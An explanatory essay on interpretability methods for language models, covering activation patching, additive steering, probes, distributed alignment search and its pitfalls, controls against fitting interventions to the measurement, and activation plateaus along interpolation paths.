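# Evaluating interventions on neural network activations by their internal effects as well as their outputs

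## What an intervention on activations is, and why the output alone cannot judge it

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Much of it relies on interventions, in which a researcher changes some of a network's activations, the numbers it computes partway through a run, then lets the run finish and compares the result with that of an undisturbed run. The change lasts for one run only and leaves the network's trained weights as they were. Researchers usually judge the change by the output, but this is not enough, because a network can arrive at the same output from very different internal states.

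### From text to probabilities

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers) for each one. It then keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, at each token position.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each layer as two additions to the residual stream. An attention block adds information from the current and earlier positions to the stream at the current position. A feedforward block, or MLP, then computes a result from the stream at that position alone and adds it to the stream. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), for example, has 32 layers and a stream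 of 4,096 numbers at each position. A five-token prompt therefore produces 160 vectors, one for each layer at each position. Each vector is an activation, and the layer and position where a researcher intervenes is the site.

After the last layer, the network multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix to get one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and scales the results to sum to one, which gives each token's probability of coming next. The prediction comes from the final position because attention at each position uses only that position and earlier ones, so no other position has access to the whole prompt.

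### One patch, step by step

An English present-tense verb agrees in number with its subject, even when another noun comes between them. After "The keys near the cabinet", the verb should be "are", although the nearest noun is singular. *Under the Hood* (2018) defines an attractor as an intervening noun of the opposite number to the subject. Researchers have long used agreement as a test case for studying language models' internals. Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, studied how individual neurons contribute to agreement. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, used 47 noun pairs and eight prepositions to build pairs of prompts like the one above.

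Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with an activation from another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the general procedure. Applied to the key and the keys, with invented scores, it goes like this:

1. The source run. The researcher runs the model on "The keys near the cabinet" and saves its activations.
2. The target run. The researcher runs the model on "The key near the cabinet" and records the logit difference, here the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Suppose it is −3.
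3. The replacement. The researcher runs the target prompt again. When the calculation reaches the chosen site, say the position of "key" at layer 4 of the twelve-layer model GPT-2 small, the saved vector for "keys" takes the place of the vector for "key".
4. The rest of the forward pass, which is the name for one complete run from input to output. The later layers compute as usual, but from the altered vector, and attention at later positions can pick it up.
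5. The readout. The researcher records the logit difference again. Suppose it is now +2.

Liu and Chen count an intervention as successful when the sign of the logit difference matches the source prompt, so this one would count. A logit difference is the logarithm of the odds between two answers. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a difference of 3.5, which means odds of about 33 to 1. In the invented case, the patch changed the odds from about 20 to 1 for "is" to about 7 to 1 for "are".

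Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference to probabilities because components add to logits more or less directly. Adding 2 to a token's logit may raise its probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability. The logit difference also ignores anything that raises both verbs' logits equally. However, the target run begins with a strong preference for "is", so an edit that merely damages the model and flattens its probabilities will move the difference from −3 towards zero, which looks like partial success. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking each answer's score separately.

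The effect of a patch also depends on where it is applied. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, patched Gemma 2B on sentences that test subject-verb agreement. Replacing the activation at the subject noun in early layers flipped the verb between singular and plural. At layer 13, an attention block carried the information about grammatical number to the final position, where feedforward neurons turned it into a preference for singular or plural verbs. A patch at the final position after the last layer would just copy the source run's logits. Because that would flip the answer in any transformer on any task, it would teach the researcher nothing about how the model handles number.

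### Steering and probes

Patching needs a second prompt to supply the new activation. Additive steering needs only a direction. If *h* is the activation at the site, the researcher replaces it with

*h* + α*v*

where *v* is a vector of the same length and α is a number that sets the strength and sign of the push. A common recipe for *v* is to average the activations from prompts that have some property, average those from prompts that lack it, and subtract. For grammatical number, that would be the mean over plural subjects minus the mean over singular ones.

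Ferrando and Costa-jussà steered the output of a single attention head in this way, using the direction along which that head's outputs varied most on English sentences. Adding the direction while the model processed Spanish sentences with singular subjects made the predicted verb plural, and subtracting it for plural subjects made the verb singular. The other top-ranked tokens mostly stayed the same. The source run determines how far a patch moves the activation, whereas in steering the researcher chooses α. Nothing in the steering formula keeps the result close to activations the model would compute by itself.

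A linear probe reads a model's activations without changing them. The researcher collects the activation *h* at one site for many sentences, labels each sentence singular or plural, and fits weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *w·h* + *b* is positive for plurals and negative for singulars. If the probe does well on new sentences, the activations carry information about grammatical number in a form that a weighted sum can extract, but this does not show whether the later layers extract it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, compare the situation to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but no one would conclude that the pond represents the word.

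A researcher can also apply a probe to an altered activation to check whether the probe now classifies it as plural. This check requires a validation probe, which is trained on separate data and not used to design the edit.

### Many internal states, one answer

Makelov and colleagues describe a network small enough to check by hand. It takes a number *x*, computes the hidden activation (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs the third entry plus twice the second. The first entry doesn't affect the output, which is always *x*. Given 3, the network computes (3, 0, 3) and outputs 3.

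On input 1, the network's activation is (1, 0, 1). This time, the patch from the run on 3 replaces only the part of the activation that lies along one direction, an equal mix of the first and second entries. The activation becomes (2, 1, 1), and the output is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, the same as on input 3. But the third entry, which normally carries the input to the output, is still 1. The output changed because the patch set the second entry to 1, and that entry is zero on every input the network can receive.

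Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make a more general argument about steering. Adding a steering vector *v* with a small strength α changes the logits by roughly α*Jv*, where *J* is the matrix of each logit's sensitivity to each entry of the activation. If a nonzero vector *v*₀ satisfies *Jv*₀ = 0, then *v* and *v* + *v*₀ produce approximately the same logits but move the activation to different places. Since *J* changes from prompt to prompt, a *v*₀ that barely affects the logits on one prompt may change them more on another.

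Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared steering vectors from two extraction methods on five traits, such as formality and sentiment, in two language models. For sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two vectors pointed in largely opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.54), yet the difference between the steered outputs was just small enough to count as negligible by the usual threshold. The outputs could also be similar because neither vector had much effect, so this result is weaker support than the algebra.

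Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) provide better evidence from a full-sized language model in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to track a state through a sequence of moves and write down each intermediate state. Part of the state was a single bit, and they found a small subspace of the activation that they could edit to flip it. After that edit, the model's next state followed from the flipped bit in 80% of test cases. They then used a standard method to build a steering vector for the same purpose, and it produced the desired next state in 64.3% of cases.

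The two edits differed in direction as well as size, though someone looking only at these scores might take them for a stronger and a weaker version of the same edit. The steering update was 2.19 times as large as the other edit, its median cosine similarity to that edit was 0.254, and at most 13.4% of its energy (its squared length) lay in the subspace that held the bit. Shih and colleagues add that later layers might still convert the steering update into the flipped bit, so the measurements show that the edits differ at the site, but not whether the rest of the computation differs too.

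A changed answer is good evidence that the site can affect the output, but it does not show that the edit produced the state the researcher intended.

### Four claims an experimenter may want to make

Suppose a researcher edits the activation at "key" and the model then writes "are". The researcher may want to make any of four claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that the edit controls the output, that it changed the intended property (here, grammatical number), that it left the model in a state it could naturally reach, or that later layers use the edited value as grammatical number.

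Outputs can show whether an intervention controls the model's choice of verb form if we compare them with the outputs of the unedited run and of an equally large push in a random direction, and check each verb's logit separately. Measuring more verbs also helps. The agreement test in *Beyond Patching* (2026) sums probability over about 1,100 pairs of singular and plural verb forms, so the score does not depend only on "is" and "are". Someone who only wants the model to write plural verbs may need no other evidence.

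The researcher has to look at the activations to claim that the edit changed grammatical number and little else. The pair "key" and "keys" makes this look easier than it is, because the prompts differ only in number. If the source prompt had been "The dogs near the cabinet", the patch would have carried over information about dogs along with the plural, and the verb would probably have changed in the same way. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022) says it is hard, and perhaps impossible, to tell whether an edit to internal representations has changed only the property of interest.

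Experimenters tend to assume that the model could have reached the altered state naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, point out that this assumption often goes untested, and that some experiments multiply internal feature values by as much as fifteen. Even when a patch replaces a whole vector with one from a real run, the new vector does not match its surroundings. In the example, the noun's position now holds "keys", while the positions of "near", "the" and "cabinet" keep whatever information they had already picked up from "key" in earlier layers. Grant and colleagues stress that how much such a departure matters depends on what the researcher wants to conclude. It may be harmless if the goal is to control the model, but it may invalidate an account of how the unedited model picks its verbs.

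The claim about later use needs the most evidence. To test it, a researcher keeps the edit fixed, changes what the later layers have to do with the edited value, and checks whether the output changes to match. If the site encodes grammatical number, a plural edit should lead to "are" in one context, "were" in another and "themselves" in a third. A vector that only promotes the token "are" would fail this test. Ferrando and Costa-jussà's result partly supports the claim, since a vector derived from English changed verb forms in Spanish, though the task was still to pick a verb. Shih and colleagues came closer to a full test. They held the edited state fixed and changed the next move, and the model's next state changed accordingly.

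Philosophers have drawn some of the same distinctions. *Representation in large language models* (2025) sets out two of the philosopher Harding's criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents something: the pattern must carry information about it, and the system must use that information to perform its task. Harding's third criterion is that the system must be able to misrepresent the thing. According to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), a successful probe supports the first criterion, and a drop in performance after a researcher removes the information supports the second. This test of use is fairly lenient, because damaging the model can also lower performance. Millière and Buckner also require that disturbance alone could not explain the change in behaviour.

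These distinctions matter in practice. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) tested whether models' explanations of their own decisions have causal access to a cue that had influenced those decisions. The experimenters could trace cue-related effects to particular components, transfer effects by patching whole components, and recover the cue's identity from activations. Each kind of evidence had its own control, and in the main set of three models, every apparently positive result failed its control. In a later extension, one result passed, on one measure in one model, but an imbalance in the size of the interventions weakened the causal interpretation.

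## Choosing an intervention without fitting it to the measurement that will judge it

A researcher can build an intervention from activations the model has already produced, or search for the edit that most changes the measured output. A large effect on that output means less after a search, because the researcher chose the edit to produce it.

The patch that put "keys" in place of "key" used a natural activation from another run. A researcher can also insert a class average, such as the average of the activations at many plural subjects, or use the difference of averages from steering. Another option is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most. None of these calculations uses the answers that the model gives after an edit, so they don't guarantee that the edit will change the verb.

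*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) classifies methods by whether and how their objective uses the intervention's effect. Representation-only methods, such as averages and PCA, ignore the effect. Effect-seeking methods always reward a larger effect, and target-aimed methods optimize for an effect of a particular size. A linear probe counts as representation-only even though it needs labelled data, because the researcher fits it to the activations rather than to the effect of an edit.

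### Distributed alignment search

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which in its usual form is an effect-seeking method. The researcher first writes a hypothesis as a small algorithm, such as "decide whether the subject is plural, then choose the verb". DAS then searches for a subspace (a set of directions at the site) whose contents behave like the algorithm's intermediate variable.

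A two-unit network from the same paper shows why the right directions may not line up with single neurons. The network receives two inputs, each 0 for false or 1 for true, and should answer true only if both are true. Its hidden units hold the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so each unit mixes both inputs. The output is the sum of the units minus 1.8, and a positive output means true.

With (0, 1) as the target input and (1, 1) as the source, the hidden units are (−0.34, 0.94) on the target and (0.60, 1.28) on the source. If the network stored the first input as a variable, copying that variable from the source to the target should change the answer to true. Copying only the first hidden unit gives (0.60, 0.94) and an output of −0.26, which is still false. But if the researcher first rotates both activations back by 20 degrees, the first coordinate equals the first input. Copying that coordinate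 and undoing the rotation gives (0.60, 1.28) and an output of 0.08, which is true.

In a language model nobody knows the rotation in advance, so DAS learns it. Let *h*ₜ and *h*ₛ be the activations at the site in the target and source runs, and let *R* be the rotation. *D* is a diagonal matrix with ones for the *k* coordinates assigned to the variable and zeros elsewhere, and *I* is the identity matrix. In the notation of Grant and colleagues, slightly simplified, the new activation is

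*ĥ* = *R*⁻¹[(*I* − *D*)*Rh*ₜ + *DRh*ₛ]

The intervention rotates both activations, takes *k* coordinates from the source and the rest from the target, and rotates the result back. With *k* = 1, the formula becomes *h*ₜ + (*v·h*ₛ − *v·h*ₜ)*v*, where *v* is a unit vector.

The algorithm supplies the correct answer for each pair of prompts. If the target is "The key near the cabinet" and the source subject is plural, the counterfactual answer *c* is "are", since that is what the algorithm would output on the target prompt if its number variable had the source's value. Training minimises

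*L*(*R*) = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*c*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, *ĥ*ᵢ)

over *N* pairs, where *x*ᵢ is the target prompt. This loss is small when the patched model gives the counterfactual answers high probability. Gradient descent changes *R* in small steps that lower the loss, while the model's own weights stay frozen. In ordinary DAS the researcher picks *k*. Boundless DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns the size of the subspace as well.

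The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of input pairs on which the patched model's answer matches the algorithm's. Geiger and colleagues reached 100% with a learned rotation on a small network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects were both equal or both unequal. A search over groups of whole neurons reached only 60%. The 100% is the best of three training runs and was scored on the training data, so it is better evidence that a suitable rotation exists than that it would work on new inputs.

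A subspace can get a perfect score and still be mislabelled. In a second experiment, on the language model BERT, DAS found a subspace that scored 100% as a variable for whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". But a further rotation split the subspace almost perfectly into parts that encoded the identities of the two words, so it apparently held the information needed to judge entailment rather than the judgement itself.

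### Why a high score is weak evidence about mechanism

Training rewards any direction that differs between the two runs and changes the answer as intended, whether or not the unedited model uses that direction.

A learned part of an activation often has more effect than the whole, which is a sign of trouble. Tanyel and Ayvaz report that DAS typically scores two to three times as high as patching the entire activation on CausalGym, a benchmark of linguistic tasks. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. So if patching the whole activation moves a logit difference by 4 and patching the learned direction moves it by 12, the remaining directions, which the learned patch omits, must move it by about −8.

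This excess can occur even if the learned direction doesn't isolate the concept more cleanly. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested another explanation, that the objective causes the excess, on the last activation before the output, where patching the whole activation has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire input. DAS with its usual loss had a much larger effect than that. When they changed only the loss, to a squared error that targeted the effect of replacing the entire input, the learned effect fell close to that target across fourteen models.

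Makelov and colleagues describe how a direction could score well without carrying the variable at all. Consider the hidden activation inside an MLP, just before the matrix *W* that writes the MLP's result to the residual stream. In GPT-2 small this activation has 3,072 entries and the result has 768, so *W* must ignore at least 2,304 dimensions. Take a direction *d* that *W* ignores but that differs between the two prompts. Take a second direction *m*, perpendicular to *d*, that is dormant: it hardly varies on natural inputs, but would change the answer if something moved it. Now let

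*v* = (*d* + *m*)/√2

and patch along *v*. The two runs differ along *v* only because they differ along *d*, so the patch adds (*d·h*ₛ − *d·h*ₜ)*v*/√2 to the target activation. *W* then erases the *d* part, and the MLP's output changes by

½(*d·h*ₛ − *d·h*ₜ)*Wm*

The two prompts' activations differ along the ignored direction, and moving along the dormant direction changes the answer. Patching along either one alone would do almost nothing. In the small network that computed (*x*, 0, *x*), the first entry is the ignored direction and the second is the dormant one.

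Makelov and colleagues looked for the same thing in GPT-2 small. They gave the model sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and end with words like "John gave a bottle of milk to", where the right answer is "Mary". They used DAS to find a direction for the order in which the names first appear. They then measured how much a patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, where 0% means no effect and 100% means no preference was left.

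| Patch at the last token, layer 8 | MLP activation | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction, ignored part removed | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

No direction in the residual stream is strictly ignored, so Makelov and colleagues removed the part of their residual-stream direction that three attention heads known to matter for the task do not read. The direction kept most of its effect, which was close to the effect of patching the whole activation. The MLP direction lost most of its effect, and patching the whole MLP made the model slightly more confident in the right name. They also found a stronger MLP direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the MLP had learned to carry name order.

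Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that natural activations usually vary in directions that the next matrix ignores, so a faithful direction may well have an ignored part too. They apply the test to the third entry of the small network, which does carry the input to the output. Patching from input 5 into input 1 along that entry gives 5, but only 1.8 after they remove the ignored part, so the test wrongly rejects a faithful direction.

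However, that calculation depends on scale. Wu and colleagues leave the remaining part at its shortened length. When rescaled to length one, it gives an output of 5, as does the remaining part of the supposedly illusory direction. So in this network, either both directions fail the test or neither does, and the dispute has to be decided on the language-model results.

Wu and colleagues point out that the MLP patch changed the predicted name in at most 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually contribute to such a prediction, so one that shifts the log-odds by half matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone. Wu and colleagues also object that a separate experiment on factual recall trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts, so the direction may only mean "return the source's answer".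 This objection seems right, but it doesn't apply to the experiment on names, where the test sentences used new names, objects and templates.

The remaining disagreement is partly about what is being claimed. The DAS result supports the claim that the MLP contains a direction that can shift the model's choice of name, but the −8% from the whole patch counts heavily against the claim that the MLP carries name order in the unedited model.

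The problem can arise without an ignored direction or a dormant one. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding one neuron to a normal English model. The neuron is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones, and nothing reads it. Patching along a direction halfway between this neuron and the model's real direction for grammatical number turns a difference in gender into a change along the number direction. Patching from "The woman next to the counter" into "The man next to the counter" can therefore produce "are", as if the model made verbs agree with gender. Unlike a dormant direction, the number direction is one the model uses all the time. The paper also reports that DAS with linear maps found such spurious features in trained models, on agreement and on two-digit addition. Researchers can judge these cases more easily in models where they have planted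 the unused pathway themselves.

More flexible maps make matters much worse. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, replace the rotation with any reversible function. They prove that some such function will match any algorithm to any network perfectly, on five conditions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable.
- Each layer keeps enough information to distinguish every input.
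- Each layer has some activation that would produce each output.
- The network has enough suitably ordered neurons to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The function can compute the input from the activation, compute the algorithm's answer for that input, and output an activation that yields that answer. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects this to an old worry in philosophy that, if implementing a computation is defined too loosely, every physical system implements every computation. Philosophers had hoped that causal requirements would rule this out, but they don't when the map is unrestricted.

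The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that training will find it. In experiments with Pythia language models on the same kind of name task, however, flexible maps reached 100% accuracy even on networks with random weights, which couldn't do the task. Accuracy was low when the test sentences used names absent from training. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's ability more closely, though Sutter, Minder and colleagues say they cannot formally justify preferring linear maps for that reason. Restricting DAS to rotations is therefore a sensible precaution, but it relies on an assumption about how the model stores information, and the parasite features show that mistakes are still possible.

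### Fitting by choosing

Nobody needs gradient descent to fit an intervention to a readout. Trying many versions and keeping the best has a similar effect.

Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, built steering vectors for behaviours such as mentioning cats, answering with emojis or refusing requests. They kept the steering formula and the methods for computing vectors fixed, and changed only the text that supplied the activations and the token positions they read. Average success across three models was 47.6% when they used activations from the last token of a prompt asking for the behaviour, and 19.8% when they averaged activations over the tokens of answers that displayed it. Most of their methods computed vectors by averaging or PCA, without training on the steered output. But a researcher who tried several sets of prompts and kept the most effective would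 still be fitting the vector to the measurement used to judge it.

Ye and colleagues report each condition's best score over a grid of layers and strengths. This is fair for comparing conditions with the same grid, but it overstates what settings chosen in advance would achieve. Suppose a researcher tests 60 settings on 50 questions each, and every setting has a true success rate of 20%. If the errors are independent, the best score will be about 33% by chance alone.

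The size of a DAS subspace raises the same problem. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) trains DAS at several sizes, keeps the best result and measures accuracy on held-out interventions. A held-out score is unbiased only if the researcher chose the size using other data. The same condition applies to a multi-step steering path that is optimised for behaviour.

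A probe causes trouble if it both builds and scores an edit. Suppose a researcher steers along the weights *w* of a probe for plural subjects, then uses the same probe to check whether the activation has become more plural. The new reading is

*w*·(*h* + α*w*) + *b* = (*w·h* + *b*) + α|*w*|²

If *w* has length 2 and α is 3, the reading goes up by 12 on every prompt, whether or not the later layers use that direction. This check cannot fail, because the increase follows from arithmetic alone.

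### A workable procedure

Suppose the aim is to find a direction for grammatical number. The following steps keep the search away from the evidence:

1. Divide the prompts into construction, calibration and test sets. Split them by noun and sentence template, because a random split would leave the same nouns on both sides.
2. Compute or train the direction on the construction set only.
3. Use the calibration set for every choice between versions: source prompts, layer, strength, subspace size and training run.
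4. Save the direction and settings. Write down the main measurement and the controls before looking at any test results.
5. Run the test once and report it, including a failure. If the result prompts a new version, that version needs new test data.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) follows much of this plan. The experimenters used Boundless DAS to look for the carry digit in two versions of a model doing addition. They trained the intervention on 1,024 pairs of problems, compared three training runs on a tuning set of 256 pairs, then froze the intervention and tested it on 64 more. The learned subspaces took up about half of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions, yet the intervention produced the correct counterfactual answer on only 1 test pair (1.6%) in one version and 8 (12.5%) in the other. Such a failure doesn't prove that the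 model has no carry variable, but it does keep researchers from reporting a poor fit as a finding.

Random controls show how much effect a similar edit has when its directions are chosen at random. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) compares each learned subspace with five random ones that have the same number of dimensions, on the same pairs of prompts. But edits with the same number of dimensions can differ in size. In a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, a patch along one random direction typically moves the activation by only about 1/64 of the distance between the two prompts' activations, while a patch along a learned direction may move it much further. The researcher should therefore also rescale the random edit to the length of the learned one.

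In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the experimenters extracted a subspace from a model and saved it before fine-tuning any of the misaligned models they planned to study. Adding it to the original model at five increasing strengths raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0.0% to 45.4%. As a control, they added a random vector of the same length at the same strengths, which produced no misaligned answers.

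A random direction controls for the size of an edit but not for the search that found it. To control for the search, the researcher can run the whole procedure on a case where it should fail, such as a rule linking verb number to the subject's gender. Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a network with random weights that performed at chance. Training DAS could not raise the accuracy when the hidden layers were small, but it could when they were orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. This comparison is therefore more important for a high score from a very wide layer than for a high score from a narrow one.

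At least one readout should also not have been used to build or calibrate the intervention. If the search used "is" and "are", the test could include "themselves", a validation probe, or a patch of the whole site. New sentences alone would not have raised doubts about the MLP direction in GPT-2, because Makelov and colleagues had already tested it on new names and templates. The doubts came from patching the whole MLP and from removing the part of the direction that has no effect on the next matrix's output. DAS had not optimised for either result.

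## Straight-line paths between two activations

An ordinary patch goes from one activation to another in a single step. A researcher can also go gradually, by inserting activations that lie between the two. Let *A* be the activation at the site in the target run and *B* the activation at the same site in the source run. The points on the straight line between them are

*h*(*t*) = *A* + *t*(*B* − *A*)

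where *t* runs from 0 to 1. At *t* = 0 the run is undisturbed, at *t* = 1 the edit is the ordinary patch, and at *t* = 0.3 the inserted vector is 70% *A* and 30% *B*. The researcher runs the model once for each value of *t* and records the same readouts every time. The two prompts and the site determine the path, so there is no direction to fit.

In the invented example, patching "keys" into the run on "The key near the cabinet" moved the logit difference from −3 to +2. Along the path, the difference might rise evenly and cross zero at *t* = 0.6, or stay near −3 until halfway and then jump. A single patch can't distinguish these cases, but measuring at intermediate points can, and it also shows where the preferred verb changes.

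Straight-line paths can also show the order in which different readouts change. Suppose a validation probe at a later layer switches to plural at *t* = 0.3, but the verb switches only at 0.6. Between those values, the probe reads plural while the model still writes "is". Testing only the two ends of the path would miss this disagreement. The order is in *t* rather than in time, since each value of *t* is a separate run.

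The end of the path is not the source run, because all the other positions still come from the target prompt. If the prompts differ only in their last token and the site is at that token, this makes no difference, and the path from *B* to *A* gives the same runs in reverse. But in the example with "key", the activations at later words already contain information about the noun by layer 4, so the reverse path is a separate experiment and can give very different results. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) describes patches between runs with correct answers and runs with made-up ones. At layer 20, patches from the runs with made-up answers spoiled 58–67% of correct answers, while patches in the other direction corrected at most 29.2% of made-up answers, against a baseline of 10.4%.

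### Flat stretches and jumps

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, rotated activations in GPT-2 small towards random directions while keeping their length constant. When they started from a real activation, the output barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees, whereas it changed immediately when they started from a randomly generated one. They acknowledge that this may only mean that GPT-2 behaves strangely on activations it would never produce.

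A path between two real activations at least begins and ends at vectors the model has computed. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, used such paths on two families of models, OLMo (1 and 7 billion parameters) and Qwen2 (0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion). They replaced the activation at the last token after the first layer, at 50 evenly spaced values of *t*, and measured

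*d*(*t*) = ‖*F*(*A*) − *F*(*h*(*t*))‖

Here *F* is the activation after the last layer, at the last token, and the bars denote the length of the difference. They then divided by *d*(1), so every curve ends at 1.

In Qwen2-0.5B, one dissimilar pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" instead of "very". The distance stayed almost flat, jumped partway along the path, and then stayed almost flat again. The other two dissimilar pairs showed the same pattern. For similar pairs, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the distance rose almost linearly.

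Janiak and colleagues then sampled 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books. The median curve was sharper in larger models. It was nearly straight in models with random weights and sharpened during training, levelling off earlier in the smaller OLMo model than in the larger one. The median curve could also sharpen because different pairs jump at closer points along the path, so they computed the steepest slope for each pair separately. The median of these slopes rose too.

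They conclude that training divides the space of activations into stable regions, within which the output hardly changes, and that dissimilar prompts lie in different regions. The flat stretches and jumps are good evidence of boundaries between dissimilar prompts, but the evidence that similar prompts share a region is weaker. Dividing by *d*(1) hides how small the total change may be, and any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough step. The contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs was also smaller in the larger Qwen2 models.

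The distance is an internal measurement, taken before the model computes any logits. For the three dissimilar pairs, Janiak and colleagues also plotted the logit difference between the two prompts' top predictions, which changed in a similar way. The jump was smoother but still present when they intervened after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B. They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

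### What produces the plateaus

Later work has confirmed and partly explained the flat stretches, which are usually called activation plateaus. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, recorded every layer after the edit in GPT-2 Large instead of only the last. The plateaus formed gradually, as each layer flattened them a little more and sharpened the boundary between them. The number of layers between the edit and the measurement mattered most.

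A jump at the end of the network therefore needn't come from a jump in any one layer. Suppose each layer moves a point at fraction *s* of the way between the endpoints to 3*s*² − 2*s*³, a gentle S-shaped curve that leaves 0, ½ and 1 unchanged. A point a quarter of the way along moves to 0.16 after one layer, 0.07 after two and 0.01 after three. After a few more layers, almost every point would be close to one of the endpoints.

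Shinkle and Heimersheim traced this effect to the MLPs. Fixing each attention block's output at its average over the path changed the curves little, but doing the same to the MLPs removed the plateaus. The plateaus remained in a version of the model without layer normalisation, the step that rescales activations before each block. These experiments used one model and a few example prompts, so they establish a mechanism only for GPT-2 Large.

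Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, report plateaus in six newer models. They rotated activations at an early layer and recorded the angle at which the second-to-last layer's response passed a threshold. They used directions for concepts such as gender, each computed as a difference of averages, and compared pairs of these directions with mixtures of the two. One of the six models is Gemma-2-9B, so the exception Janiak and colleagues noted does not seem to cover the whole Gemma family.

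If a model corrects small errors while preserving meaningful features, a mixture should have to go further than a pure direction before the response leaves the plateau. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim describe this with an exponent that equals 2 when mixtures have to go no further than pure directions. The median was 2.30 for the concept directions and 2.02 for random ones. By their formula, an exponent of 2.3 means that an evenly balanced mixture has to go only about 5% further (in the sine of the angle), so the effect is consistent but small.

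The cause of the plateaus is also unclear. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that they might reflect a general robustness that models learn, or a tendency to return activations to a curved surface on which natural ones lie. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) likewise describes paths through the residual stream that correct themselves, most strongly in the lower layers. Under either explanation, the altered activation may differ from the original for several layers before the difference shrinks, so a flat output doesn't mean that the edit had no effect.

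### An even change can look like a jump

Researchers often plot the probability of an answer instead of its logit, which can make a gradual change look like a jump. Suppose "is" and "are" are the only possible answers, and the log-odds of "are" rise evenly from −4 to +4 along the path. The probability of "are" is 1/(1 + *e*^−*L*), where *L* is the log-odds.

| *t* | Log-odds of "are" | Probability of "are" |
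|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0.02 |
| 0.25 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | +2 | 0.88 |
| 1 | +4 | 0.98 |

The log-odds rise by the same amount in every quarter of the path, but the probability rises by 10 percentage points in the first quarter and 38 in the second. At the midpoint, the probability is rising about fourteen times as fast as at either end. Someone looking only at the last column might mistake this steep rise for a switch inside the model.

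Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found this pattern in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked the model yes-or-no questions about whether it would say certain things, and measured the probability of the answer that fitted a persona, such as a psychopathic one. They varied the strength *m* of a steering vector and the number *N* of example answers in the prompt. In their account, both change the model's belief that the persona applies, according to

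log-odds = *am* + *b* + *γN*^(1−*δ*)

where *a*, *b*, *γ* and *δ* are constants fitted to the data. Steering adds a fixed amount to the log-odds per unit of strength, so the probability follows an S-shaped curve. Across five personas, predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had an average correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities. The formula also predicted how many examples it would take to tip the model into the persona at a given strength. An abrupt change in behaviour can therefore follow from a steady change in log-odds.

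The relationship held only within a limited range of strengths, from −3 to 3 for three of the personas and from −1.5 to 1.5 for the other two. Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, and in some other models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct, it had no clear effect. Bigelow and colleagues also fitted averages over many prompts, which could form a smooth S-shaped curve even if every prompt had a sharp jump at its own threshold. Because the fit uses output probabilities, it doesn't show that activations in later layers change evenly.

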